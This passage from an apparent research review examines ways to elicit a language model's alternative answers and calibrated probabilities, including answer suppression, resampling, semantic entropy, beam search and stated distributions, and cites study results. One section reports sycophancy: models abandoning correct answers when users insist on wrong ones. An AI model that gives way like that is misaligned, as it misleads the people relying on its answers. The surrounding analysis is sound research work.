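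These results show that low-ranked answers can be correct. On MetaTool, Jev gave the second correct item an average of only 0.11 in the full list but 0.71 once the first was removed, so a reader who dismissed everything below 0.2 would have missed it. The results don't show how a model recovers from a mistake, because the removed item was correct and another correct one remained.

Ratios seem less stable when the list's length changes a lot. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that as the number of options grows, the right option's score in Llama-3.1-8B falls much faster than the wrong options' score. Under Luce's axiom, adding options should lower both in the same proportion. A longer list is also more likely to contain one very tempting wrong option, which could account for part of the difference. The formula should therefore be safer for removing one option from four than for cutting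 a list of hundreds down to a few.

### Second answers after a mistake

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to those on people, in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They took the multiple-choice questions that each of seven models had answered wrongly, replaced the model's chosen option with a meaningless token, and asked the model again. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the second answer was right between 39.7% and 58.0% of the time, depending on the model. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the range was 30.9% to 48.6%.

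With three real options left, chance is 33.3%. The seven models averaged about 47% and 40%, so their second choices carried some information, though less on the medical questions. LLaMA 3 8B scored below chance on those, and Mixtral only just above it.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to select every option they considered correct on the questions they had got wrong. When the models selected several, the right option was among them 79% to 94% of the time. This is higher than the accuracy of the second answers, but a model that selected every option would score 100%. The models also selected their original wrong answer 67% to 92% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how they would rank it against the right option.

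*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks each question twice, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option the second time rather than removing an answer. If the model's answer changes, the method treats this as a sign that the model doesn't know, and abstains. The paper evaluates four small models, with two to eight billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four tests.

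Their counts imply that about half of the models' switches away from wrong answers ended on the right one, although they describe the models as switching between wrong answers. The tables give the number of answers that were right in the second round and the number that were right in both rounds, and the difference is the number of wrong answers that the models corrected.

| Test | Wrong first answers | Switched to another option | Switches that reached the right answer |
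|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| QASC | 125 | 39 | 29 (74%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 184 | 89 | 45 (51%) |
| SuperGPQA | 249 | 143 | 57 (40%) |
| All four | 644 | 301 | 153 (51%) |

Chance is again 33%. The overall figure is far above it, but the result for SuperGPQA, the hardest test, could be luck. Second choices were most often right where the models knew most, as one would expect if the right answer is often a close second when a model gets an easy question wrong. The figures also cover only the switches that the models made unprompted. The 322 wrong answers that stayed the same may have been the ones with the weakest alternatives or the ones the models were most confident in, so 51% isn't an estimate of how often a forced second answer would be right.

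The models abandoned 149 of their 956 right answers from the first round, or 16%, compared with half of the wrong ones. Since there were more right answers to lose, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, leaving 960 right answers. Asking again helped find doubtful answers but hardly improved accuracy. The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times in 1,600 questions.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, set a harder task. He showed models a question they had already answered, told them their earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without showing them the earlier answer. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would normally answer and avoid it. In a control version, Ackerman told the model that a transmission error had lost its response and asked it to choose again. This control measures how many answers change merely because the prompt has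 changed.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, after allowing for the control. For twelve models, Ackerman could also compare the new multiple-choice answers with the original probabilities. He used two question sets, giving 24 combinations of model and question set. In 19 of these, the model changed its answer more often than in the control. In all 19, its new answers to questions it had first got wrong were correct more often than expected by chance. In 14 of the 19, the new answers matched the model's original second choice more often than expected by chance.

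This is good evidence that the ranking below the top answer partly holds when the prompt changes. Four of the five exceptions were Gemini models in reasoning mode, where the token in second place may mean very little. In seven of the 14 successful cases, the model's probabilities also became more evenly spread, which suggests that the message made the answers noisier in addition to ruling one out.

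### Why "you are wrong" is more than exclusion

A message that the first answer is wrong is a piece of evidence, and its effect depends on who sends it and why. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of receiving the message if that answer were right:

P(B given the message) ∝ P(B) × P(message given B)

This reduces to the exclusion formula only if the questioner never rejects a right answer and is equally likely to reject A whichever other answer is right. Suppose the questioner always rejects wrong answers but also rejects 30% of right ones. Once it rejects A, the probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.31, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.17. B is then barely ahead of A, and a sensible model might well stay with A.

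The message can also be informative about the question. A teacher who warns that the obvious answer is wrong may be asking a trick question, which makes a surprising answer more likely. Suppose the questioner never rejects a right answer and is twice as likely to send the message when the fourth answer is right as when the second or third is. The second, third and fourth answers then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The fourth answer is now as likely as the second, although the model's knowledge of the subject has not changed.

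Post-training with human feedback can reward a model for going along with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measures how often models give up a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one, even though the prompt contains all the evidence they need. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

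gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly, but when the user insisted, it no longer gave the correct answer on 67 of them. It declined to answer 34, adopted the user's answer on 19, and gave some other wrong answer on 12. The remaining two replies contained no single answer. Treating each new reply as the model's second choice would therefore misread most of them.

Models change their answers under pressure more often when the first answer is wrong. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested models over several turns of conversation and found that up to 50% of initially wrong answers had changed by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% of initially correct ones. A change under pressure is therefore a useful sign that the first answer may be wrong, even if the new answer is unreliable.

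In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals for Multiple Choice Type Questions*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) show how the wording of a rebuttal can determine the result. They put two physics problems to 17 versions of OpenAI's models. They then started new conversations in which the model appeared to have given an answer that they had written themselves. A user message called that answer incorrect, presented another option as correct, with an explanation, and asked whether the model agreed. They tried every pair of planted answer and rebuttal ten times.

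One problem asked which of five paths a steel ball would take after its string broke. Six of the weaker models accepted the rebuttal every time. Each of the five options was the rebuttal equally often, so these models scored exactly 20% on their second answers, the same as random guessing. GPT-4.1-mini rose to this score from 0%, while GPT-5-nano at its highest reasoning setting fell to it from 32.5%.

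The strongest models mostly kept their scores but did not clearly improve. GPT-5 went from 77.5% to 79.5% at its highest reasoning setting, from 80% to 67% at medium and from 52.5% to 44.5% at low, while o3 stayed at 45%. Each first-answer score comes from only 40 trials, so the smaller differences could be chance. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 kept the planted answer 88% of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

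The other problem, about a basketball rolling down a ramp, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning never gave the best answer at first, but did so 66.7% of the time after the rebuttal. That answer appeared in four of the six pairs, as either the planted answer or the rebuttal, and the model chose it every time it appeared. The model could recognise the right answer but not produce it on its own. This is encouraging for conversations between people and models, but it doesn't measure the model's own second choice, because the researchers supplied the alternative.

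### Earlier answers in the prompt

A conversation also usually contains the first answer, which can pull the next answer towards it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tests this by replaying a model's first reasoning and answer before giving it advice. The replay protected right answers from bad advice, but it also stopped good advice from correcting wrong ones. It protected right answers even when the researchers attributed the replayed solution to another participant, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the answer as its own. Starting a fresh conversation is therefore a safer way to look for alternatives than continuing the old one.

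Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use this influence to measure uncertainty. Their method, iterative prompting, adds an earlier answer to the prompt as a possible answer and then repeats the question. If the answers vary only because the question has several good ones, the first should not affect the second:

P(second answer given question and first answer) = P(second answer given question)

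A large shift toward an answer suggested in the prompt is a sign that the model doesn't know the correct answer. A model that knows the capital of the United Kingdom should keep answering "London" after the prompt has suggested Paris, while a model that doesn't know may become much more likely to repeat the suggestion.

The same effect is a problem when the analyst suppresses answers by instruction. The analyst has to name two excluded answers to get a third choice and three to get a fourth, so the prompt moves further from the original question at each step. If earlier answers have the most influence on questions the model has learned least about, the list will be least trustworthy where a user most wants alternatives.

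### When the removed answer was right

An answer can still be correct after it is removed from the list. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the analyst replaces the first answer with "none of the others". The new option should get 0.6, and the other three should keep their probabilities. If the model instead spreads the 0.6 over the other three, it is making the same mistake as the mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree.

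Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, ran this test on two sets of exam questions by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU.

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced by "none" |
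|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models recall answers instead of reasoning, but neglect of the residual would explain it at least as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below chance, so it was avoiding the "none" option, perhaps because that option is seldom correct in ordinary exams. Scores generally fell less for newer models, and least for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now old, so current ones may do considerably better.

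Lucky guesses in the original answers can't explain the drop either. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test using only questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" for about 60% of these questions, and LLaMA 3 70B chose it for only 23% to 25%.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* that accuracy dropped by 30% to 50% across 28 models when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Accuracy stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option, so the phrase itself did little harm. Accuracy fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its chosen option was only about 0.03 lower on average when "none of the above" was correct, so its confidence gave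 little warning that the right answer was missing.

People have similar trouble when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, a relative drop of about a third. DeepSeek-V3's relative drop was slightly smaller, from 90.8% to 65.7%.

Training can reduce this neglect but may overcorrect. Tam and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on questions of this kind, and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing "none" more often, whether or not the right answer was listed.

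To choose "none" correctly, a model must reject every other option, and models are poor at rejecting options. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) asked models to pick the wrong one of two options. This is logically the same as picking the right one, but the models did it unreliably, and their mistakes accumulated when they eliminated options one at a time from longer lists. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), some models calculated a correct result that wasn't listed, then kept recalculating until they got one of the listed numbers. This happened in about 29% of Gemma's outputs on multiple-choice questions and 14% of Llama's.

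One reason may be that models don't treat the options as mutually exclusive. Wang and colleagues asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, again using only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. This resembles the answers of the students whose separate probabilities for four majors added up to more than one. A model that accepts several options can still choose the best of them, but it has no good basis for deciding that none is right.

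### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares the accuracy of second answers with both chance and the formula. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* checks the formula but doesn't measure recovery from mistakes. Wang and colleagues measure recovery but don't compare it with the success rate that the first-round probabilities implied. Nobody appears to have published the model equivalent of Yeon and Rahnev's test, which would check the formula and measure recovery on the same questions. Nobody appears to have tried all four forms of suppression on the same questions and models either, or tested whether the probabilities after suppression are calibrated.

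The 47% average in the MMLU test is hard to judge without knowing what success rate the first-round probabilities implied. If they implied 60%, the models achieved (47 − 33.3) ÷ (60 − 33.3), or 51%, of the predicted advantage over chance, about the same share as the people who chose among six symbols. If they implied 47%, the models achieved all of it.

The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would record a model's probabilities for the options in several thousand multiple-choice questions and keep the questions it got wrong. They would then delete the option it chose and ask again in a fresh conversation, rotating the option letters to cancel any bias toward particular letters. They would also need a control in which they deleted the least likely option instead. If the top answer often changed here too, the changes after deleting the first choice would partly reflect the model's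 instability rather than its ranking of the alternatives.

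## Asking the same question many times

Resampling is the simplest way to find a model's alternative answers. The analyst asks the same question many times, in a fresh conversation each time, and counts the answers. Unlike suppression, this leaves the question unchanged, and it works through interfaces that hide token probabilities. It also suits models that reason before answering, because every draw includes a new chain of reasoning and the counts average over the chains. However, resampling takes many draws, and the counts measure only how often a model gives an answer, which can be very different from how likely the answer is to be right.

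### Drawing and counting

The analyst fixes the prompt and the temperature, samples n answers, groups the ones with the same meaning, and divides each group's count by n. If 12 of 20 answers are ibuprofen, its estimated probability is 0.60.

The distribution of sampled answers depends on the temperature. Suppose four one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02, so the last two rarely appear in the samples, although the model is the same.

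For an answer with true probability p, the estimate has a standard error of

√[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

and the chance that the answer never appears in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer with a probability of 0.2 therefore has a standard error of 0.13 after ten draws and 0.04 after 100. The table also shows how often an answer with a probability of 0.2 gets a higher count than a particular rival with a probability of 0.1.

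| Draws | Standard error at p = 0.2 | Chance of missing an answer with p = 0.1 | Chance of missing an answer with p = 0.02 | Chance that the 0.2 answer outranks the 0.1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 35% | 82% | 62% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.5% | 36% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.04 | below 0.01% | 13% | 96% |

Ten draws are usually enough to identify an answer that is much more likely than the rest, but too few to rank the others reliably. An answer with a probability of 0.02 needs 149 draws for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and estimating the probability of much rarer outputs requires other methods.

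### Grouping by meaning

Answers that are letters or numbers are easy to count, but free-form answers can express the same meaning in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made grouping answers by meaning a standard step. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when given the same prompt asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

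Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a group of its own. The method then computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities P(c):

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The result is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads across different meanings. Suppose ten replies to the headache question name ibuprofen four times, paracetamol three times, acetaminophen twice and aspirin once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping paracetamol and acetaminophen, which are the same drug, lowers it to 0.94.

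Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models, drawing ten answers to each question. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, it marked the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The main version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but a version that only counts them did about as well. The models are now old, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

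Grouping answers requires judgement about how much detail matters. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave the full date and others only the year. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and measured uncertainty where there was probably none. A looser rule would avoid this but could merge answers that really differ, such as two variants of a protein.

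Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then resampled the answers to those questions, which in effect gives each claim its own answer distribution.

Semantic entropy is a single number and doesn't identify the second answer, but the groups of answers used to calculate it do. An analyst who wants to use those groups should check the sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, narrowed further to those that together held 90% of the probability. This is a common way to avoid nonsense, but an answer that begins with an excluded token won't appear however many times the analyst samples.

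### The winner's curse

The usual way to turn samples into a confidence is to take the most frequent answer and report its share of the draws. On average, this share is higher than the model's probability for that answer, because an answer is often the most frequent partly by chance. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the most frequent answer's share of ten draws averages 0.62.

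Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, correct this by splitting the draws in half. They choose the most frequent answer in one half and measure its share in the other, which played no part in the choice. In the example, the average share is then exactly 0.5. They also define the quantity being estimated, which earlier work had left vague, as the probability of the meaning the model expresses most often. They prove that both estimates converge to this value as the number of draws grows.

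Splitting the samples introduces its own bias. The most frequent answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's most frequent answer overall, and the share measured in the second half is then too low. This error is smaller than the winner's curse when the top two answers are very close, and larger when they are somewhat further apart. Both errors disappear when one answer is far ahead.

The researchers drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of factual questions. Splitting the draws lowered calibration error for all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.012 on average. The remaining errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Part of the improvement may be misleading, because the models were overconfident, and any downward bias in an overconfident model's confidence makes it look better calibrated. Nearly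 all of the calibration error therefore has a cause other than the winner's curse, and more draws would not remove it.

### Beam search

Random sampling also wastes draws on repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that when answers were two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of ten random draws repeated an earlier one. They propose using beam search instead. It keeps the M most probable partial answers at every step, whereas greedy decoding keeps only one and extends it with the most probable token. Beam search ends with M different strings and their probabilities.

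One of their examples is a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, who died of breast cancer. Ten random draws from a small Gemma model gave "cancer" four times, "breast cancer" three times and three other strings once each. Beam search gave ten different strings, of which the most probable were "cancer" at 0.228, "tuberculosis" at 0.154 and "breast cancer" at 0.089. None of the random draws gave "tuberculosis", and ten draws will miss a string with that probability about 19% of the time.

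The strings still need to be grouped by meaning. Beam search guarantees that their wordings differ, but some of them repeat the same answer. When the same model was asked which Beethoven symphony is the Pastoral, the first three strings were "sixth", "6" and "6th".

To measure confidence, Fadeeva and colleagues rescale the M probabilities so that they sum to one, then add up how far each string differs in meaning from the model's answer, weighted by those probabilities. This removes the random variation between runs but ignores everything outside the M strings. They prove that the exchange is sure to reduce the expected error if the strings together hold a probability of more than

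1 − 1 ÷ (2√M)

which is 0.842 for ten strings. Only 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions met this condition, rising to about 41% for the shortest answers. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, and beam search usually did better in practice as well. Across six question sets, it improved the simplest confidence score for all six models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of good and bad answers and 0 is a random one, the score rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for Llama 3.1 8B's base version, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for Qwen 3 8B's.

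When the goal is to list alternative answers, it is better not to rescale the probabilities. The ten strings in the Ferrier example have a total probability of 0.64, so an analyst can report the remaining 0.36 as the probability of strings outside the list. Beam search needs access to token probabilities, and its advantage had disappeared by about seven tokens. With long chains of reasoning, the most probable strings would probably be near-copies of one chain. The experiments test confidence in the top answer, so they don't show whether beam search's second answer is right more often than random sampling's.

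### Frequency and the chance of being right

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives each answer can be a poor guide to which answer is right. The simplest reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In the experiment by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 48% of one question set, but its most frequent answer to a question made up 84% of its sampled answers on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the five models were right only 5% to 21% of the time, with calibration errors between 0.44 and 0.67.

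Resampling can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the answers don't disagree. Farquhar made the same point about semantic entropy in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of his study, adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Low agreement is therefore much stronger evidence that something is wrong than high agreement is that an answer is right.

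Post-training makes a model more likely to repeat the same answer. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. Training on text rewards a 60-to-40 spread, as described earlier, but training that gives one point for each right answer does not. A model that always says A earns 0.60 points on average, while one that says A 60% of the time and B 40% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the model to stop answering B, even though B has a 40% chance of being right. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, gave 200 identical replies when it was instructed to answer A with a probability of 0.7.

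Fadeeva and colleagues' results suggest that agreement also becomes less informative after post-training. With ten random draws, the score for ordering good and bad answers fell from 0.505 for the base version to 0.379 for the post-trained version of Llama, from 0.477 to 0.327 for Qwen, and from 0.630 to 0.206 for Gemma. The researchers didn't design this as a test of post-training, and the two versions may also differ in accuracy and in how they phrase answers, so lost variety is only one possible cause.

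A question with several correct answers causes the opposite error, making a well-informed model look doubtful, as in the pair of headache questions. Wang and colleagues found that this affects larger models more. They used 12,000 similarly worded questions on subjects such as awards, rivers and political offices, with equal numbers having one, two, four and six correct answers. Agreement was 15 percentage points lower on questions with six correct answers than on those with one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though its accuracy was higher. The drop was only 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because it knew fewer of the correct answers and so had fewer to choose between.

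One remedy is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most probable answer's. This works well when the top answers are all correct. But a model that splits its probability between one right and one wrong answer could get the same total as a model that splits it between two right ones. Confidence is steadier when the model judges each answer separately. Llama's average confidence measured this way fell only from 79% to 76%, although it should have risen along with the accuracy.

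### Answers that never appear

Sampling misses some right answers that the model can recognise. Gekhman and colleagues asked for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. On 9% of questions, their probe gave the top rank to a right answer that was not among the samples. Drawing more than their 1,000 samples would have found little more. On the author questions, the last 200 draws added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

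One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 draws. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.98. Only the probe put both correct names above all the wrong ones. This is a milder case than the 9%, since "Volvo" was also correct and did appear in the draws.

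The table shows how often the three models would have been right, on average, if an analyst had chosen their answer in different ways.

| How the analyst chooses the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One random draw | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 draws | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score among the draws | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, after adding the right answer if it was missing | 32.0% |
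| Perfect choice among the draws | 44.3% |

The most frequent answer was wrong on 78% of the questions. On 29% of those, a right answer appeared among the other draws, but neither the counts nor the probe could reliably pick it out. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses. A thousand draws can include dozens of different names, so finding the right one among them is weaker evidence of knowledge than finding that it was the second most frequent answer.

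Reasoning produces some answers that direct sampling misses. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning mode on and off, drawing 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. They measured how often at least one of k draws was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and question set, and the gap often widened as k grew. The figure nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on one set. Most of the questions involved a single fact, so there was little to work out step by step.

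They traced the improvement to two causes. The first was the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single draw still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The second was the content of the reasoning. Giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning, with the reasoning mode off, produced most of the improvement seen with full reasoning. But when some of those facts were made up, the model's final answer was more likely to be wrong.

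A model can therefore have at least two generation distributions for one question, and an answer that is absent from 100 direct replies may be common after reasoning. However, the measure favours variety, because a mode that produces more different guesses will hit the right answer more often in 100 draws, even if the model is no better at identifying which guess is right.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in larger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models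 recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not know without it.

The gap might look smaller under other definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The original passage may also have made some facts easier to guess. Still, the models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of a fact than with direct ones, but recognised the right option equally well when both kinds were multiple-choice. This supports the view that a model can have an answer available without producing it when asked.

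### Asking one person twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Guessing again immediately gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and guessing again three weeks later gave roughly a third.

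The arithmetic shows why the delay helped. If two guesses have errors of the same size with a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by the fraction

(1 − ρ) ÷ 2

The reduction is 50% when the errors are independent, 5% when their correlation is 0.9, and zero when their correlation is 1. The benefit is proportional to how independent the second guess is. After three weeks, people had probably forgotten their first guess and were less anchored to it.

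Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, found a way to make a person's two estimates more independent without a wait between them. They told people to assume that their first estimate of a historical date was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for these people than for people who had just answered twice.

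A language model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answers, so its draws are independent, unlike a person's repeated guesses. But they all come from the same distribution and share its errors. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over 101 draws is right only about 2% of the time. Voting removes the randomness of sampling and leaves the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. That is why the most frequent answer among 1,000 draws beat greedy decoding by less than one percentage point in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

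Changing the wording of the question, or whether the model reasons first, can change the errors the model makes. Fifty draws on each of two wordings would therefore probably reveal more alternatives than 100 draws on one. The pooled counts would describe a mixture of two distributions, so the analyst should also keep separate counts for each wording. An answer that leads under only one wording is less secure than its pooled count suggests.

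## Asking the model to state its alternatives with probabilities

An analyst can ask the model to list its candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of drawing fifty answers and counting them. This takes a single reply and works through any interface that returns text. The analyst can also ask for the chance that each answer is correct, which counts don't measure. But the model produces these figures in the same way as any other text, so they may not match how often it gives each answer when sampled or how likely each answer is to be correct.

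### Three ways to ask

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang and colleagues compared the three usual prompts. All three tell the model to reason first and then list its answers and confidences in a machine-readable format. The replies in the table are invented examples about a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen.

| Format | What the prompt asks for | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
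| One answer with a confidence | A final answer and a confidence from 0 to 1 | Appendicitis 0.9 |
| The k best guesses (here k = 2) | Two guesses and the probability that each is correct | Appendicitis 0.8, kidney stone 0.3 |
| Full distribution | Fewer than five candidates and "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1 | Appendicitis 0.6, kidney stone 0.2, bowel obstruction 0.1, none of the above 0.1 |

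The first format gives no information about the alternatives. The second includes one, but its probabilities here add up to 1.1, and they can't total more than 1 if only one diagnosis can be correct. In the third, the model can raise one probability only by lowering another, and there is a separate entry for the probability that the answer is not on the list. Multiple-choice questions don't need that entry because the list of options is complete.

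### From one confidence to a full distribution

In 2022, Lin and colleagues became the first to get calibrated written probabilities from a language model. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, pairing its own answer to each question with its accuracy on questions of that type. For example, if GPT-3 got a type right 30% of the time, it was trained to state 30% confidence.

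They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic, and the skill transferred only in part. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the answer's token probability (0.374) or a fixed confidence (0.341). On multiplication and division, the written confidence scored 0.155, no better than a fixed one (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104).

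*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that post-trained chat models could state useful confidences without such training. The researchers also tried asking for several guesses, because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on three sets of factual questions.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
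|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer's share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One stated guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two stated guesses | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four stated guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one greatly reduced the error on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but mainly by lowering GPT-4's confidence overall. After temperature scaling, which corrects general overconfidence, GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ (lower is better) was 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four. The extra guesses hadn't made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An analyst with enough seed questions could have got much the same benefit by asking for one guess and scaling its confidence.

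Asking for a full distribution seems to do more than lower the model's confidence. The next table gives the calibration errors that Wang and colleagues measured, averaged over three multiple-choice tests and two sets of open questions.

| Model | Questions | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
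| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple-choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

Accuracy stayed about the same. On the multiple-choice tests, GPT-4.1's confidence was also more informative when it stated a full distribution. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 65% when it stated only a single confidence.

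Much of the improvement comes from requiring the probabilities to sum to one. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's calibration error rose from 0.136 to 0.223 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.100 to 0.175 on open ones. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the unconstrained probabilities by their total. This lowered the errors to 0.109 and 0.125, but on open questions it made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

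Asking for a distribution works poorly on some questions. On MedQA, a medical exam that GPT-4.1 got 94% right, it raised the model's calibration error from 0.053 to 0.073. On olympiad mathematics, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain of calculation leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list.

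Better prompts haven't solved overconfidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, still describes current models as often systematically overconfident and notes that reinforcement learning can make this worse. Asking for words instead of numbers doesn't solve it either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models rank probability words much as people do but assign them inflated probabilities, and that neither using a larger model nor asking for an explanation reliably fixes this.

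Nearly all of these results concern the top answer. Tian and colleagues asked for up to four guesses but scored only the one with the highest probability. Wang and colleagues did the same in their main experiments and call it common practice. A model could therefore get the same calibration errors as in the two tables above even if its second, third and fourth guesses were random names.

### Round numbers and totals above one

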